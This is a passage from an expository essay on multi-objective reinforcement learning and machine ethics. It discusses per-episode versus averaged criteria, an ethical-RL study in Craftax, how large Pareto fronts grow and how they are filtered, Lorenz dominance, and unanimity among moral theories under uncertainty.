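| E | (8, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Coin between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| E two-thirds of the time, C one-third | (5.33, 5.33) | **5.33** | 2 |

The coin scores 5 under SER because its average is $(5,5)$. Under ESR it scores 0, because every run is either $(10,0)$ or $(0,10)$, and the lower score in each is 0. A coin tossed before each run can never do better under ESR than the better of the two policies it chooses between, since an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. So for a council that judges each run separately, B is the best of these options and the convexity theorem is irrelevant.

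Which criterion fits depends on who bears the losses and whether a later gain can repair them. If the same people live with the agent every day and a good day makes up for a bad one, averages matter. Even then, alternating between A and C is better than either choosing B or tossing a coin each morning. Over two days, alternating delivers $(10,10)$, with a lower total of 10, while B delivers $(8,8)$. The coin delivers $(10,10)$ only half the time and otherwise $(20,0)$ or $(0,20)$, so its expected lower total is 5. The choice between SER and ESR is therefore partly a choice about what counts as one run.

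If each episode affects different people, nobody experiences the average. Deschamps and colleagues imagine that the truck with two large clients serves only one of them, chosen at random, in each episode. Over many episodes this is fair to both, but in any one episode a client receives nothing and might cancel the contract. If rights were at stake instead of deliveries, half of the people affected would get a score of 0 so that the average could reach 5.

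Tossing a coin is easiest to defend as a fair lottery when two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided and there is no acceptable compromise. The coin treats them equally, and many people accept the result for that reason. The defence is weaker here because B is an acceptable compromise. A council that rules out the coin and runs B gives up one point on each score on average, but it never has a run with a score of 0 on rights.

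Few people would object to randomizing the routes of a fleet of self-driving cars so that they don't all jam the same road, as Deschamps and colleagues suggest. But they describe random choices as ethically questionable, or even impossible, in fields that need strong guarantees, such as medicine. Grand-Clément adds that a doctor might struggle to explain a randomized treatment policy, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Where such objections hold, the agent can't use the mixtures that made the front convex, so linear weights again can't find policy B.

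### Four ways to train an agent in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much the difference between averages and single runs matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, builds tools and fights or avoids creatures. The game's own score was one objective, and avoiding violations of an ethical rule was the other. There were three rules, each of which the agent could break for extra points:

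- *No Killing*: don't kill harmless creatures such as cows, though growing plants for food is allowed.
- *Sustainability*: don't harvest more than eight units of wood per episode.
- *Proportional Force*: don't kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training:

1. **Scalar penalties.** The agent loses 10 points for each violation. In some versions the episode also ends, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
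2. **A linear weight sweep.** The agent maximizes a weighted sum of game score and penalty, with five different weights on the penalty.
3. **A Lagrangian constraint.** The designer sets a budget for the average number of violations per episode, and the algorithm raises the penalty when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent stays below.
4. **A per-episode utility.** The designer states how many violations an episode may contain, and the agent maximizes the expected utility of each episode's totals, which is the ESR criterion.

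The fourth method uses an explicit formula. If an episode ends with game score $R$ and $v$ violations, and the budget is $k$ violations, then

$$u(R,v)=\sigma\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for positive inputs and close to 0 for negative ones. With a budget of one, an episode that scores 35 is worth 35 if it contains no violations, about 33.9 if it contains one, and about −1.9 if it contains two. (A stricter version tolerates none and charges 10 for each.) To train on this, Singh and colleagues include the running totals in what the agent observes and reward each step by the change in $u$. The changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, much like the record of past deliveries that would fix the truck's reward.

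Including controls and variations, the study had 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting. Singh and colleagues then scored all the agents in the same environment, which counted violations but didn't penalize them.

The four methods were indistinguishable on averages. An agent with no ethical penalty scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Every method scored 5 to 6 points lower than that when it brought violations close to zero, and between those extremes the methods traced much the same front. This is expected from the convexity results, because average score and average violations both depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Some linear weighting can therefore match any average that the fourth method achieves.

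The methods differed in how they spread their violations over episodes. These are the No Killing results for the agents that Singh and colleagues matched by score, where the "worst tenth" is the tenth of episodes with the most violations:

| Training method | Mean score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
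| Per-episode utility, budget of one | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight sweep | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Part of the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 probably comes from an imperfect match. The weight-sweep agent scored a point higher and committed nearly twice as many violations on average, which would make its worst episodes look bad under any method. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favours the weight sweep because of its higher score, but the agent earned that score partly by killing more. The Lagrangian agent is a much closer match, and the difference there is small but statistically significant. The effect was larger under the Sustainability rule, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode utility and 3.73 with the Lagrangian constraint. However, one training run in that test collapsed, and one weight-sweep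 setting did better on averages. Testing the third rule revealed little because even an unconstrained agent hardly ever broke it.

Agents trained with the per-episode utility could see their running totals, which might have helped them by itself. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving the same information to agents trained with linear weights, and the worst episodes stayed about as bad as those of a similar weight-sweep agent. So the training objective seems to be responsible for the improvement, at least in this one game with three runs per setting.

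The study is good evidence against judging an agent's ethics by averages alone, but it is no evidence that an agent can do without an exchange rate, because the method with the fewest bad episodes also has the most explicit utility function of the four. Within its budget, the formula subtracts one point per violation, while the first kill adds about 2.5 points. The agent therefore gains by killing one animal per episode, and it did so in about half of them. Singh and colleagues describe the moral parameters as "stated, visible, and hand-chosen", so somebody who thinks that killing a cow for a few points is wrong can see which number to change.

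The per-episode criterion also does not fully prevent good episodes from making up for bad ones, although Singh and colleagues say it does. An agent that scores 34 without violations in every episode has an expected utility of 34. An agent that scores 39 in every episode, with two violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, has an expected utility of about 34.9. ESR does not average violations over episodes before applying the formula, but it does average the resulting utilities, so a large enough gain in the other episodes can justify a small risk of a bad one.

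Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to learn the utility from pairs of episodes that they had labelled with their own rule. The network didn't help where the examples contained many violations, and it backfired under Proportional Force, where no example contained more than one. At a game score of 40, the learned utility was −21.9 for an episode with three violations and −26.2 for an episode with one, so the worse episode ranked higher.

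### What a single reward can express

The Craftax agents could train on a single reward because they observed their running totals. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express a per-episode budget if the state leaves those totals out. Suppose one agent kills one cow in every episode and another kills two in every second episode, but overall they take each action in each state as often as each other. Both then collect the same expected total from any such reward. Under a budget of one violation per episode, however, the first agent does far better, because the second exceeds the budget in half its episodes. Once the state includes a count of earlier kills, a designer can penalize the second kill more than the first.

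A utility applied to averages over many runs is harder to express as a single reward. Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines which multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks Markovian rewards cannot express. The coin is a simple multi-objective example. Under SER with $u=\min$, A and C each score 0 and the coin scores 5. But with any single reward, the coin's expected return is the average of A's and C's, so it can't be higher than both. Extra memory doesn't help, because an agent's record of the current run doesn't include the outcomes of other runs.

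The argument extends to every ranking of policies that depends only on their value vectors, provided that stochastic policies are allowed and the ranking covers all of them. A single Markov reward with the same discount factor can reproduce such a ranking in full only if the ranking is given by linear weights. If a reward reproduces the ranking, two policies with the same value vector must have the same expected return, so the return depends only on the value vector. The return also mixes in proportion, so a policy halfway between two others gets the average of their returns. A function with both properties must be a weighted sum of the scores, plus perhaps a constant.

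A reward can still lead to the right policy without reproducing the whole ranking. Under SER with $u=\min$, the best policy is the mixture worth $(5.33, 5.33)$, and a reward with weights of 7/15 on welfare and 8/15 on rights makes that mixture optimal. But C and E are also optimal under that reward, so an agent trained on it could end up running C, whose utility under the council's formula is 0.

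## How large fronts become and how they are cut down

A council that wants to avoid ending up with C by accident can look at the whole front before choosing, which takes a minute with four policies. Real agents have many more policies, and dominance often removes few of them, so someone has to shorten the list before anyone can read it. Every way of shortening it involves a moral judgment, though some of these judgments look like technical settings.

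### An agent with a million undominated policies

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so an agent with $a$ actions and $s$ states has $a^s$ possible policies. With 5 actions and 20 states, that is about 95 trillion. Most of these may be dominated, but that isn't guaranteed.

Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent for which dominance removes nothing. The agent makes a series of decisions, and each one gives points to one objective or the other. The first decision is worth 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. With three decisions, the eight possible policies score

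$$(0,7),\ (1,6),\ (2,5),\ (3,4),\ (4,3),\ (5,2),\ (6,1),\ (7,0).$$

Every policy's scores on the two objectives add up to 7, so no policy can gain on one without losing on the other. Each further decision doubles the number of policies, and twenty decisions produce 1,048,576 undominated policies.

All of these points lie on one straight line. If the agent may randomize, it can produce the rest on average by mixing the two end points, which also form a convex coverage set. If it may not, deciding whether any deterministic policy dominates a given value vector is NP-hard, according to proofs that Perny and colleagues cite. No known algorithm answers that question quickly in every case.

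### Random scores

The doubling agent is an extreme case. For a more neutral benchmark, suppose there are $n$ policies and $k$ objectives, and that every score is an independent random draw. The expected number of undominated policies, $M(n,k)$, is then

$$M(n,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M(i,k-1)}{i},\qquad M(n,1)=1.$$

To see why, we sort the policies from best to worst on the last objective. Only policies higher on the list can dominate the $i$-th one, and they all beat it on that objective, so it is on the front if none of them dominates it on the other $k-1$ objectives. On average, $M(i,k-1)$ of the top $i$ policies are undominated on those $k-1$ objectives, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the $i$-th policy has a chance of $M(i,k-1)/i$ of being on the front. Adding these chances for all the policies gives the formula.

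| Objectives | Undominated out of 1,000 | Undominated out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 104 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,880 |
| 10 | 765 | 103,300 |

(A common approximation, $(\log n)^{k-1}/(k-1)!$, is accurate only when policies vastly outnumber what the objectives can sort. For 1,000 policies and ten objectives it gives 99 instead of 765.)

With two objectives, dominance removes nearly all of 1,000 policies. With ten, it removes less than a quarter. Ilienko and Jin (2026) found in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that there are probably no dominated policies once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of policies. For 1,000 policies, this threshold is about 20 objectives. The probability that one policy beats another on all 20 is 1 in $2^{20}$, and there are 999,000 ways to pick a winner and a loser, so the expected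 number of cases of dominance in the entire list is slightly less than one.

Fronts tend to grow as objectives are added, which is a problem for anyone who wants a separate score for each virtue, as Ghasemi and Crowley do. If a designer split five objectives into ten independent ones, the expected front for a set of 1,000 policies would grow from 157 to 765 policies.

Moral scores are unlikely to be independent. If two objectives ranked all policies in the same order, one policy would dominate the others, and if they ranked them in exactly opposite orders, every policy would be on the front. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) reports that, between these extremes, the number of undominated points typically grows like $\log n$ when the two scores are roughly independent, and like $\sqrt n$ when a high score on one tends to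 come with a low score on the other.

A simple way to model opposed objectives is to draw policies at random from all those whose scores add up to no more than a fixed budget. The formulas in *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) imply that about 55 of 1,000 such policies are undominated with two objectives, and about 242 with three. With independent scores, the numbers were 7.5 and 28.8. Hard moral choices are hard because their objectives compete for the same time, money or attention, so they probably resemble the budget model more closely.

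### What algorithms find

Learned sets of policies are much smaller than these numbers suggest. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan a public transport line through the Chinese city of Xi'an. They divided the city into 841 cells and grouped the cells by house price. Each group was one objective, scored by how much of its travel demand the line would satisfy. A Pareto Conditioned Network, which takes target scores as input, ended up with fewer than ten policies for up to three groups and more than sixty for ten.

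Sixty policies with ten scores each is a lot for a council to read, and the true front may be far larger. The network trained for only 30,000 steps, and the quality of its set collapsed with more than seven groups. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing number of undominated solutions the network had to learn from. A rival algorithm that searches by linear weights became so slow that they stopped testing it at six groups. A short list from a learning algorithm can therefore mean either that few good compromises existed or that the algorithm missed most of the good ones.

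Luo and Pappas say that much of the literature considers computing the exact front intractable except for very small problems, but their method does so when the agent may randomize and is judged on long-run averages. The policies at neighbouring corners differ in one state, so with $s$ states and $a$ actions, each corner has at most $s(a-1)$ neighbours on the front (80 for an agent with 20 states and 5 actions). Luo and Pappas also prove that, for any increasing function of the average scores on $k$ objectives, a mixture of at most $k$ deterministic policies from the front achieves the best result. A council with ten objectives would never need to mix more than ten policies, although it would still have to identify them.

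Röpke's algorithm approximates fronts for any class of policies, including deterministic ones. It repeatedly uses a single-objective learner to search for an undominated policy that improves on a given list of scores by at least some tolerance on every objective. If the learner finds one, the algorithm adds it to the set. If not, it rules out that region and searches another. For a fixed number of objectives, the number of searches grows only polynomially, but the guarantee assumes that every search returns the correct result. A neural network may fail to find a policy that exists, so Röpke adds a procedure for correcting earlier results when a later discovery contradicts them.

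### Treating similar policies as the same

Approximation also shortens the list, because one policy can stand in for others with similar scores. Röpke's definition uses an additive tolerance $\tau$. It requires that for every policy on the front, the shortened list contain one whose scores differ from it by at most $\tau$ on each objective. With $\tau=3$, E and A can stand in for each other, since E's welfare score is 2 lower than A's and its rights score is 3 higher. The definition allows the list to keep either one, so the council may be offered E, which has some respect for rights, or A, which has none.

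An additive tolerance also depends on the units. If rights scores triple, A and E differ by 9 points on rights, so the list has to include both. The designer who sets $\tau$ is deciding which differences in rights are too small to matter, and has to do the same for welfare.

Perny and colleagues use a *multiplicative* tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead. Policy $x$ can stand in for policy $y$ if

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,x_i\ \ge\ y_i\quad\text{for every objective } i.$$

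Tripling the rights scores triples both sides of the comparison, so the units no longer matter. With a tolerance of one third, E can stand in for A (8 increased by a third is more than 10) and for B (3 increased by a third is 4), which leaves only C and E. A can't stand in for E, because zero increased by a third is still zero.

But this result depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every rights score would give A a score of 10 and E a score of 13, and A could then stand in for E. A multiplicative tolerance therefore makes sense only if a score of zero has a definite meaning, such as no respect for rights at all. A moral theory that only compares acts with each other doesn't supply such a zero.

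For the agent with 1,048,576 undominated policies, Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 are enough with a tolerance of 10%. In another example with about a billion undominated policies, a method that looks for the shortest possible list needed only 8. These problems have only two objectives, however. The upper limit of 146 comes from dividing the range of scores into steps of 10%, and each further objective multiplies it by 146, so with three objectives it is 21,316.

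*Clustering* groups policies with similar scores and shows one from each group. It requires a measure of distance, which again compares differences in welfare with differences in rights. If a designer wants three groups and uses straight-line distance, A and E form a group because they are 3.6 apart, while E and B are 4.1 apart. If the designer triples the rights scores, E and B become the closest pair, and A gets its own group.

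The Xi'an study deals with units by rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 before measuring how close two results are, so the distances depend on which policies are available. Suppose the agent discovers F, the policy worth $(20,0)$ that pressures people into reporting that they are content. F removes A from the front and doubles the range of welfare scores, so differences in welfare count half as much. E and B become the closest pair and one of them is dropped from a list of three, so a policy that nobody should choose changes which acceptable policies the council sees.

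### Minimum scores and missing objectives

A floor of 3 on rights leaves B, C and E, and adding a floor of 4 on welfare removes C. Setting the rights floor at 3 means judging that no amount of welfare excuses a lower rights score.

Floors that seem modest individually can exclude most policies when combined. If 1,000 policies have independent scores on ten objectives and the designer excludes the worst tenth on each, only about 349 policies pass all ten floors. If each floor is the median, about one policy passes on average, and often none does. A designer who sets median floors one by one has therefore nearly picked a single policy without intending to.

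Dropping an objective also shortens the list. Without the rights score, A is the only undominated policy of the original five. Dropping an objective is easier to justify when it nearly always agrees with another, because it then does little except lengthen the list. But the two may agree only on the policies seen so far. A designer might notice that honest agents also score well on welfare, drop honesty as redundant, and then train an agent that finds F.

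### Lorenz dominance

The last method, *Lorenz dominance*, adds a principle of fairness to Pareto dominance. Economists use it to compare distributions of income, and Perny and colleagues apply it to policies. Under Lorenz dominance, moving points from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the transfer is no larger than the gap between the scores. So $(10,10)$ is better than $(14,6)$, although neither Pareto-dominates the other.

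A policy's *Lorenz vector* lists the running totals of its scores, added from lowest to highest. For two objectives, it contains the lower score and the sum of both scores. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

| Policy | Original scores | Lorenz vector | Kept? | Rights tripled | Lorenz vector | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | no | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | no |
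| B | (4, 4) | (4, 8) | **yes** | (4, 12) | (4, 16) | no |
| C | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | no | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | **yes** |
| D | (3, 3) | (3, 6) | no | (3, 9) | (3, 12) | no |
| E | (8, 3) | (3, 11) | **yes** | (8, 9) | (8, 17) | **yes** |

With the original scores, only B and E remain. E removes A and C because its minimum score is 3 and its total is 11, while A and C each have a minimum of 0 and a total of 10. B has a higher minimum than E but a lower total, so neither removes the other, and the council must still choose between them.

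Perny and colleagues point out that the method needs no weights or targets, only a preference for fair solutions. It does, however, need a common scale. A and C have the same Lorenz vector, so the method counts 10 points of welfare with no respect for rights as equal to the reverse. When the rights scores triple, the method keeps C and removes B. Pareto dominance does not change when scores are rescaled this way, so a designer who replaces it with Lorenz dominance loses that advantage and in effect makes an intertheoretic comparison.

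C survives in the right-hand half of the table because no fairer policy can match its large total. Michailidis and colleagues describe it as a limitation that a very high score on one objective can keep an unequal policy on the list.

The preference for even scores also needs a justification. It has one in Xi'an, where each objective is the percentage of one group's travel demand that the line satisfies. People in poorer districts could reasonably complain if a line served only the rich ones. But welfare and respect for rights are not groups of people with a claim to equal shares. Somebody who thinks that rights matter much more than welfare has no reason to prefer B to C just because B's scores are even.

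Michailidis and colleagues let the user relax the principle by choosing a value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They average the sorted scores, with weight $\lambda$, and the Lorenz vector, with weight $1-\lambda$, and then compare the results for dominance. For the five policies, A and C become $(0,10)$ for every $\lambda$, and E becomes $(3,\,11-3\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is at most 1/3, only B and E are undominated. Above 1/3, A and C are undominated too. A designer who raises $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore brings back A and C, each of which scores zero on one objective.

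Lorenz dominance usually shortens the list a lot. It cuts the million undominated policies of the doubling agent to the two that score 524,287 on one objective and 524,288 on the other. Perny and colleagues also changed the example so that raising the lower score by 1 point lowers the higher score by 2. Every gain in fairness then reduces the total, and the number of policies left is again exponential. In Xi'an, the version of the network that searches for Lorenz-undominated policies kept fewer than ten for any number of groups.

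With more than four groups, that network also beat the Pareto version on *hypervolume*, a standard measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates. Hypervolume does not measure fairness, so the restriction seems to have helped by giving the network fewer targets to learn.

### Who does the filtering

Critics of fronts can use all this to argue that keeping the front doesn't leave the decision to the people affected. If a front has 765 policies and a council can study five, whoever selects the five has made most of the decision. Even with the four policies of the running example, the result depends on the method of reduction: a tolerance of one third leaves C and E, Lorenz dominance leaves B and E, and dropping the rights score leaves only A. Large fronts are also harder to read, and length is only part of the reason. With two objectives, a council can go through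 the front in order and see how much each step gains on one objective and loses on the other. With three or more, there is usually no such order, and comparing 157 policies in pairs takes 12,246 comparisons.

Defenders can reply that a filter is at least explicit. A council can debate a rule such as "no policy scores below 3 on rights", and if it changes its mind, it can apply a different floor to the same front. Weights hidden in a reward function are harder to question, and they decide more of the trade-offs than a floor does.

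This is a good reply when somebody computes the whole front first and then filters it. Many methods filter earlier to save time. Perny and colleagues compared the two orders on problems with three objectives and 50 states. Approximating the Pareto front and then applying Lorenz dominance took 169 seconds with a tolerance of 10%, whereas searching directly for Lorenz-undominated policies took 4.8 seconds. The Xi'an networks apply the fairness principle during training, to decide which past results to learn from. Michailidis and colleagues describe stricter forms of dominance as "implicitly encoding preference information without relying on explicit weights". With early filtering, the agent never learns the policies that the filter excludes, so if a council later rejects that preference, somebody has to train the agent again, just as they would after a change of weights.

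A full front can be too large to compute in practice, so Deschamps and colleagues point to the utility-based approach, which uses information about people's utility to narrow the search. This is reasonable if the people affected supplied that information. If the designer guessed it, the critics are right that the designer made the decision.

The defenders' other reply is that even a coarse front protects the council from policies that are worse in every respect. How much this helps depends on the number of objectives. With five independent objectives and a million policies, dominance eliminates more than 99.8% of the policies without anyone having to compare welfare with rights, but with twenty objectives and a thousand policies, it eliminates about one policy.

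An approximate front doesn't always offer even that protection. With a multiplicative tolerance of one third, D can stand in for B, since 3 increased by a third is 4. The definition allows this even though B dominates D. A council could then choose D as a balanced compromise, although B is better on both scores. Röpke's algorithm prevents this if its learner works as intended, because it adds only undominated policies to the list.

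## What agreement among moral theories settles

Even an exact front protects a council from D only if dominance is a good reason to reject a policy. Discarding D has looked so far like the one step that needs no moral judgment. To test this, we can treat each objective as a moral theory's ranking, so that the welfare scores give one theory's ranking of the five policies and the rights scores give another's. Dominance is then agreement among theories, and it comes in two strengths:

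- *Weak unanimity*: if every theory ranks x above y, prefer x to y.
- *Strong unanimity*: if x Pareto-dominates y, prefer x to y, even if some theories rank the two level.

Five policies make ten pairs, and strong unanimity settles two of them, B over D and E over D. Weak unanimity settles only B over D, because E and D tie on rights.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain the appeal of unanimity in *Moral Uncertainty*. If every theory that someone takes seriously forbids one option and permits another, choosing the forbidden option seems wrong-headed, even if the true moral theory recommends it. Unanimity is in this sense a standard for choosing sensibly given one's beliefs. Applying it requires only a list of the theories that count, without a common scale or degrees of belief.

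### Which theories count

Suppose the council adds a theory of non-interference, which favours whichever policy meddles least in people's lives, and suppose that policy is D.

| Theories on the list | Pairs settled by strong unanimity |
|---|---|
| Welfare | 10 |
| Welfare and rights | 2 |
| Welfare, rights and non-interference | 0 |

The new theory ranks D above B and E, so D returns to the front however the theory ranks the other options. Even without such direct opposition, agreement becomes rarer as more theories are added, just as fronts grow when a designer adds objectives.

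How much the council believes the new theory makes no difference. Even if it gives non-interference one chance in a thousand of being right, it has to treat an objection to B based on that theory the same as one based on a theory it gives even odds. The council could leave out theories below some threshold of belief, but it would then need the degrees of belief that unanimity was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also need a rule for counting theories. If utilitarianism comes in twenty versions and each falls below the threshold, counting them separately removes utilitarianism altogether.

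Unanimity can't be manipulated by listing the same theory twice. Under Kolker and colleagues' method of counting regrets, by contrast, adding a second version of utilitarianism with identical verdicts doubled its objections. But someone can still block every agreement by adding one theory with opposed rankings, or create agreement by removing theories. A designer who leaves out non-interference is making a moral judgment, which may well be right, that one reason for preferring D doesn't count.

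### Theories that only permit or forbid

Some theories don't rank policies from best to worst. Suppose the rights theory forbids any policy with a rights score below 3 and permits the rest, and a designer records this as 0 for A and 1 for the others. B, C, D and E now tie on rights, so under strong unanimity their welfare scores decide all six pairs among them. E beats the other three, and the front shrinks to A and E. C, which had the highest rights score, drops out because the ban doesn't distinguish between respecting rights fully and respecting them just enough. Weak unanimity settles no pairs, since no policy is strictly better than another on both rights and welfare.

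Strong unanimity's six verdicts depend on counting two permitted options as equally good. Some bans do imply this, but a person who forbids serious violations may still think that fewer minor ones are better, and she would then disagree with removing C.

MacAskill and colleagues use "permissible" in a stricter sense, for an option that no available option beats. In that sense the welfare theory permits only A and the original rights theory permits only C, so both theories forbid E. A council that rejected every option that all the theories forbid would discard B, D and E and keep the two extremes, A and C. The intuition about forbidden options doesn't support this, because it applies only when there is an alternative that every theory permits, and here there is none.

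Permissibility in this sense also depends on which policies are available. Both theories permit B if the only alternative is D, but forbid it when all five policies are available. The theories' rankings stay the same, so dominance still works. A case in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) raises a bigger difficulty. A self-driving car in a tunnel can drive straight on and kill three pedestrians, or swerve sharply into the wall and probably kill its passenger. Given only these options, people might judge that it must swerve. But suppose the tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, seriously injuring one pedestrian and perhaps injuring the passenger. Szabo and Modgil suggest that the sharp swerve then becomes supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what morality requires.

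The swerve was a duty when there were only two options, but adding a third made it optional. A designer who scores each policy once and stores the results can't represent a theory like this. She would have to score the policies again for each set of available policies, and adding a policy that nobody chooses could change which others are on the front.

### Theories that take no side

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, doubts that dominance settles even the cases where it looks most useful, in which one option carries a moral risk and the other carries none. For example, avoiding meat is almost certainly permissible, while eating it may be wrong, so it seems that one should avoid it without having to weigh anything. But many people have non-moral reasons to eat meat, and they take seriously some views on which those reasons make eating it the better choice, so the views they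 consider don't all favour avoiding it. Counting only moral reasons would restore the argument, but that assumes moral reasons always override the others, a controversial claim that people should also be unsure about.

Tarsney then discusses Jacob Ross's argument about moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Ross imagines being 99% confident in nihilism and 1% confident in a theory on which he should send a runaway trolley to the left. Nihilism gives him no reason to send it to the right, so he should send it left. If the argument works, a theory in which he has only 1% confidence determines what he should do.

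But nihilism doesn't rank the two tracks as equal. It doesn't rank them at all, and treating a missing ranking as harmless can be disastrous. Suppose an agent prefers x to y whenever some theory favours x and none favours y. MacAskill showed in an earlier article that three theories can then produce a cycle:

| Theory | Its only ranking | Option it can't compare with the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | X above Y | Z |
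| Second | Y above Z | X |
| Third | Z above X | Y |

Each option loses to another, so the front is empty and the agent has nothing to run. MacAskill fixes this by applying the principle only if every theory that doesn't favour x ranks x and y as equal. This blocks the cycle, but it also blocks Ross's argument. Tarsney restores the argument by using a definition of equality from the philosopher John Broome. Roughly, two options are equal if neither is better than the other and both compare in the same way with everything else. Nihilism meets this condition trivially. The first theory in the table doesn't meet it for X and Z, because it ranks X above Y but doesn't rank Z above Y, so the cycle stays blocked.

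A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that a thorough nihilist also denies that anybody *should* follow a dominance principle. Somebody with 99% confidence in such nihilism can have at most 1% confidence in the principle by which she would ignore it. Tarsney thinks any solution would have to treat the principle as binding even on people who disbelieve it. He concludes that dominance reasoning isn't enough by itself, even in the cases that suit it best.

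Value vectors can hide the difference between a missing verdict and a tie, because every entry has to be a number. If a theory of duties gives no verdict on most of an agent's policies and the software records each missing verdict as 0, those policies appear to tie. Strong unanimity then removes some of them from the front based on the remaining theories' rankings, although the theory of duties never ranked the policies as equal.

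### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The example's clearest verdict is that B is better than D. Suppose that under B, the agent gives people firm advice about their lives. If they feel obliged to follow it, B scores 5 on welfare and 0 on rights. If they ignore it, B scores 0 on welfare and 5 on rights. D scores 3 on both whatever happens. One team of analysts scores the policies for welfare and thinks there is an 80% chance that people will follow the advice. Another scores them for rights and puts the chance at 20%. Each team calculates an expected score of 4 for B, so B dominates D.

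The teams agree only because they disagree about the facts. If they used the same forecast, the result would be different:

| Chance that people follow the advice | B's welfare score | B's rights score | What the theories agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | nothing |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | D above B |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | nothing |

B scores above 3 on welfare only if the chance is above 60%, and above 3 on rights only if it is below 40%. So B cannot dominate D if both scores use the same forecast, and D dominates B under any forecast between 40% and 60%.

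Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In his example, everybody in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-modernizing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a way of life they consider backward, while others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an outside organization shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build. The organization can rely only on the two groups' reasons, which conflict.

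Mongin extends the objection to cases with no factual disagreement. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin would disregard this agreement as well. That seems too strong as a rule for moral theories, because rival theories nearly always have different reasons, so unanimity would hardly ever apply. For example, a utilitarian may condemn a fraud for the suffering it causes, while a theorist of rights may condemn it for the deception. Agreement is more suspect when it rests on incompatible forecasts, because at least one of them must be wrong.

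One remedy is to count an agreement only if the parties share their beliefs as well as their values. Mongin finds that even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose an urn contains 10 white balls and 90 black ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white thinks the other person probably drew black, so she answers "odd" with 90% confidence. Someone who drew black also thinks the other probably drew black, so she answers "even". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is even and their unanimous answer is wrong.

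Pooling the information removes the problem, since two people who compared their balls would both answer "even". The usual multi-objective agent is less exposed to the problem because it estimates all its scores from the same runs. The risk is greater when separate teams supply the scores, or when a reward depends on somebody's prediction of effects that the simulation doesn't include.

### When theories differ about risk

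Moral theories can disagree about how much caution is required even when they are applied to the same forecast. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to the view that a morally uncertain agent should maximize expected moral value, and to a larger family of rules. He attributes the failure to the assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared across theories. The problem arises when an agent is unsure how risk-averse morality requires it to be, because hedging between theories can then violate another kind of dominance, which compares the outcomes of two options in each possible state of the world.

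The coin that chooses between A and C illustrates the conflict. Suppose the agent believes equally in the welfare theory and the rights theory, and puts their scores on a common scale. The agent gets A if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails, and both options have an average score of 5. B averages 4, so the agent would prefer the coin's result to B whichever way it landed.

Now suppose the welfare theory scores a gamble by its average result and the rights theory by its worst. Before the toss, the coin scores 5 on welfare and 0 on rights, for an average of 2.5. The agent therefore chooses B, although it knows it would prefer the coin's result however the coin lands. If both theories scored gambles by their worst result, the coin would score $(0,0)$ and B would rank higher on both theories. Unanimity among theories would then favour B, while dominance across the two outcomes would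 favour the coin.

MacAskill and colleagues don't find Nissan-Rozen's argument compelling, because they think somebody who is really unsure how risk-averse to be shouldn't accept the dominance principle it relies on. Their reply is reasonable in the coin example. If it is wrong to gamble with people's rights, the coin is wrong because it is a gamble, and looking at heads and tails separately leaves that out. But a council that accepts the reply can no longer assume that an option is better just because the council would prefer its result in every case. The front changes too, because the coin no longer dominates B once the rights score records the worst result.

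### A robot that overrules both theories

Szabo and Modgil describe an agent that can reject an option even though every theory ranks it higher. Their firefighting robot, FROBO, is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could treat dozens of patients, the room on the right contains one unconscious patient, and FROBO can deal with only one of the fires. It consults two theories:

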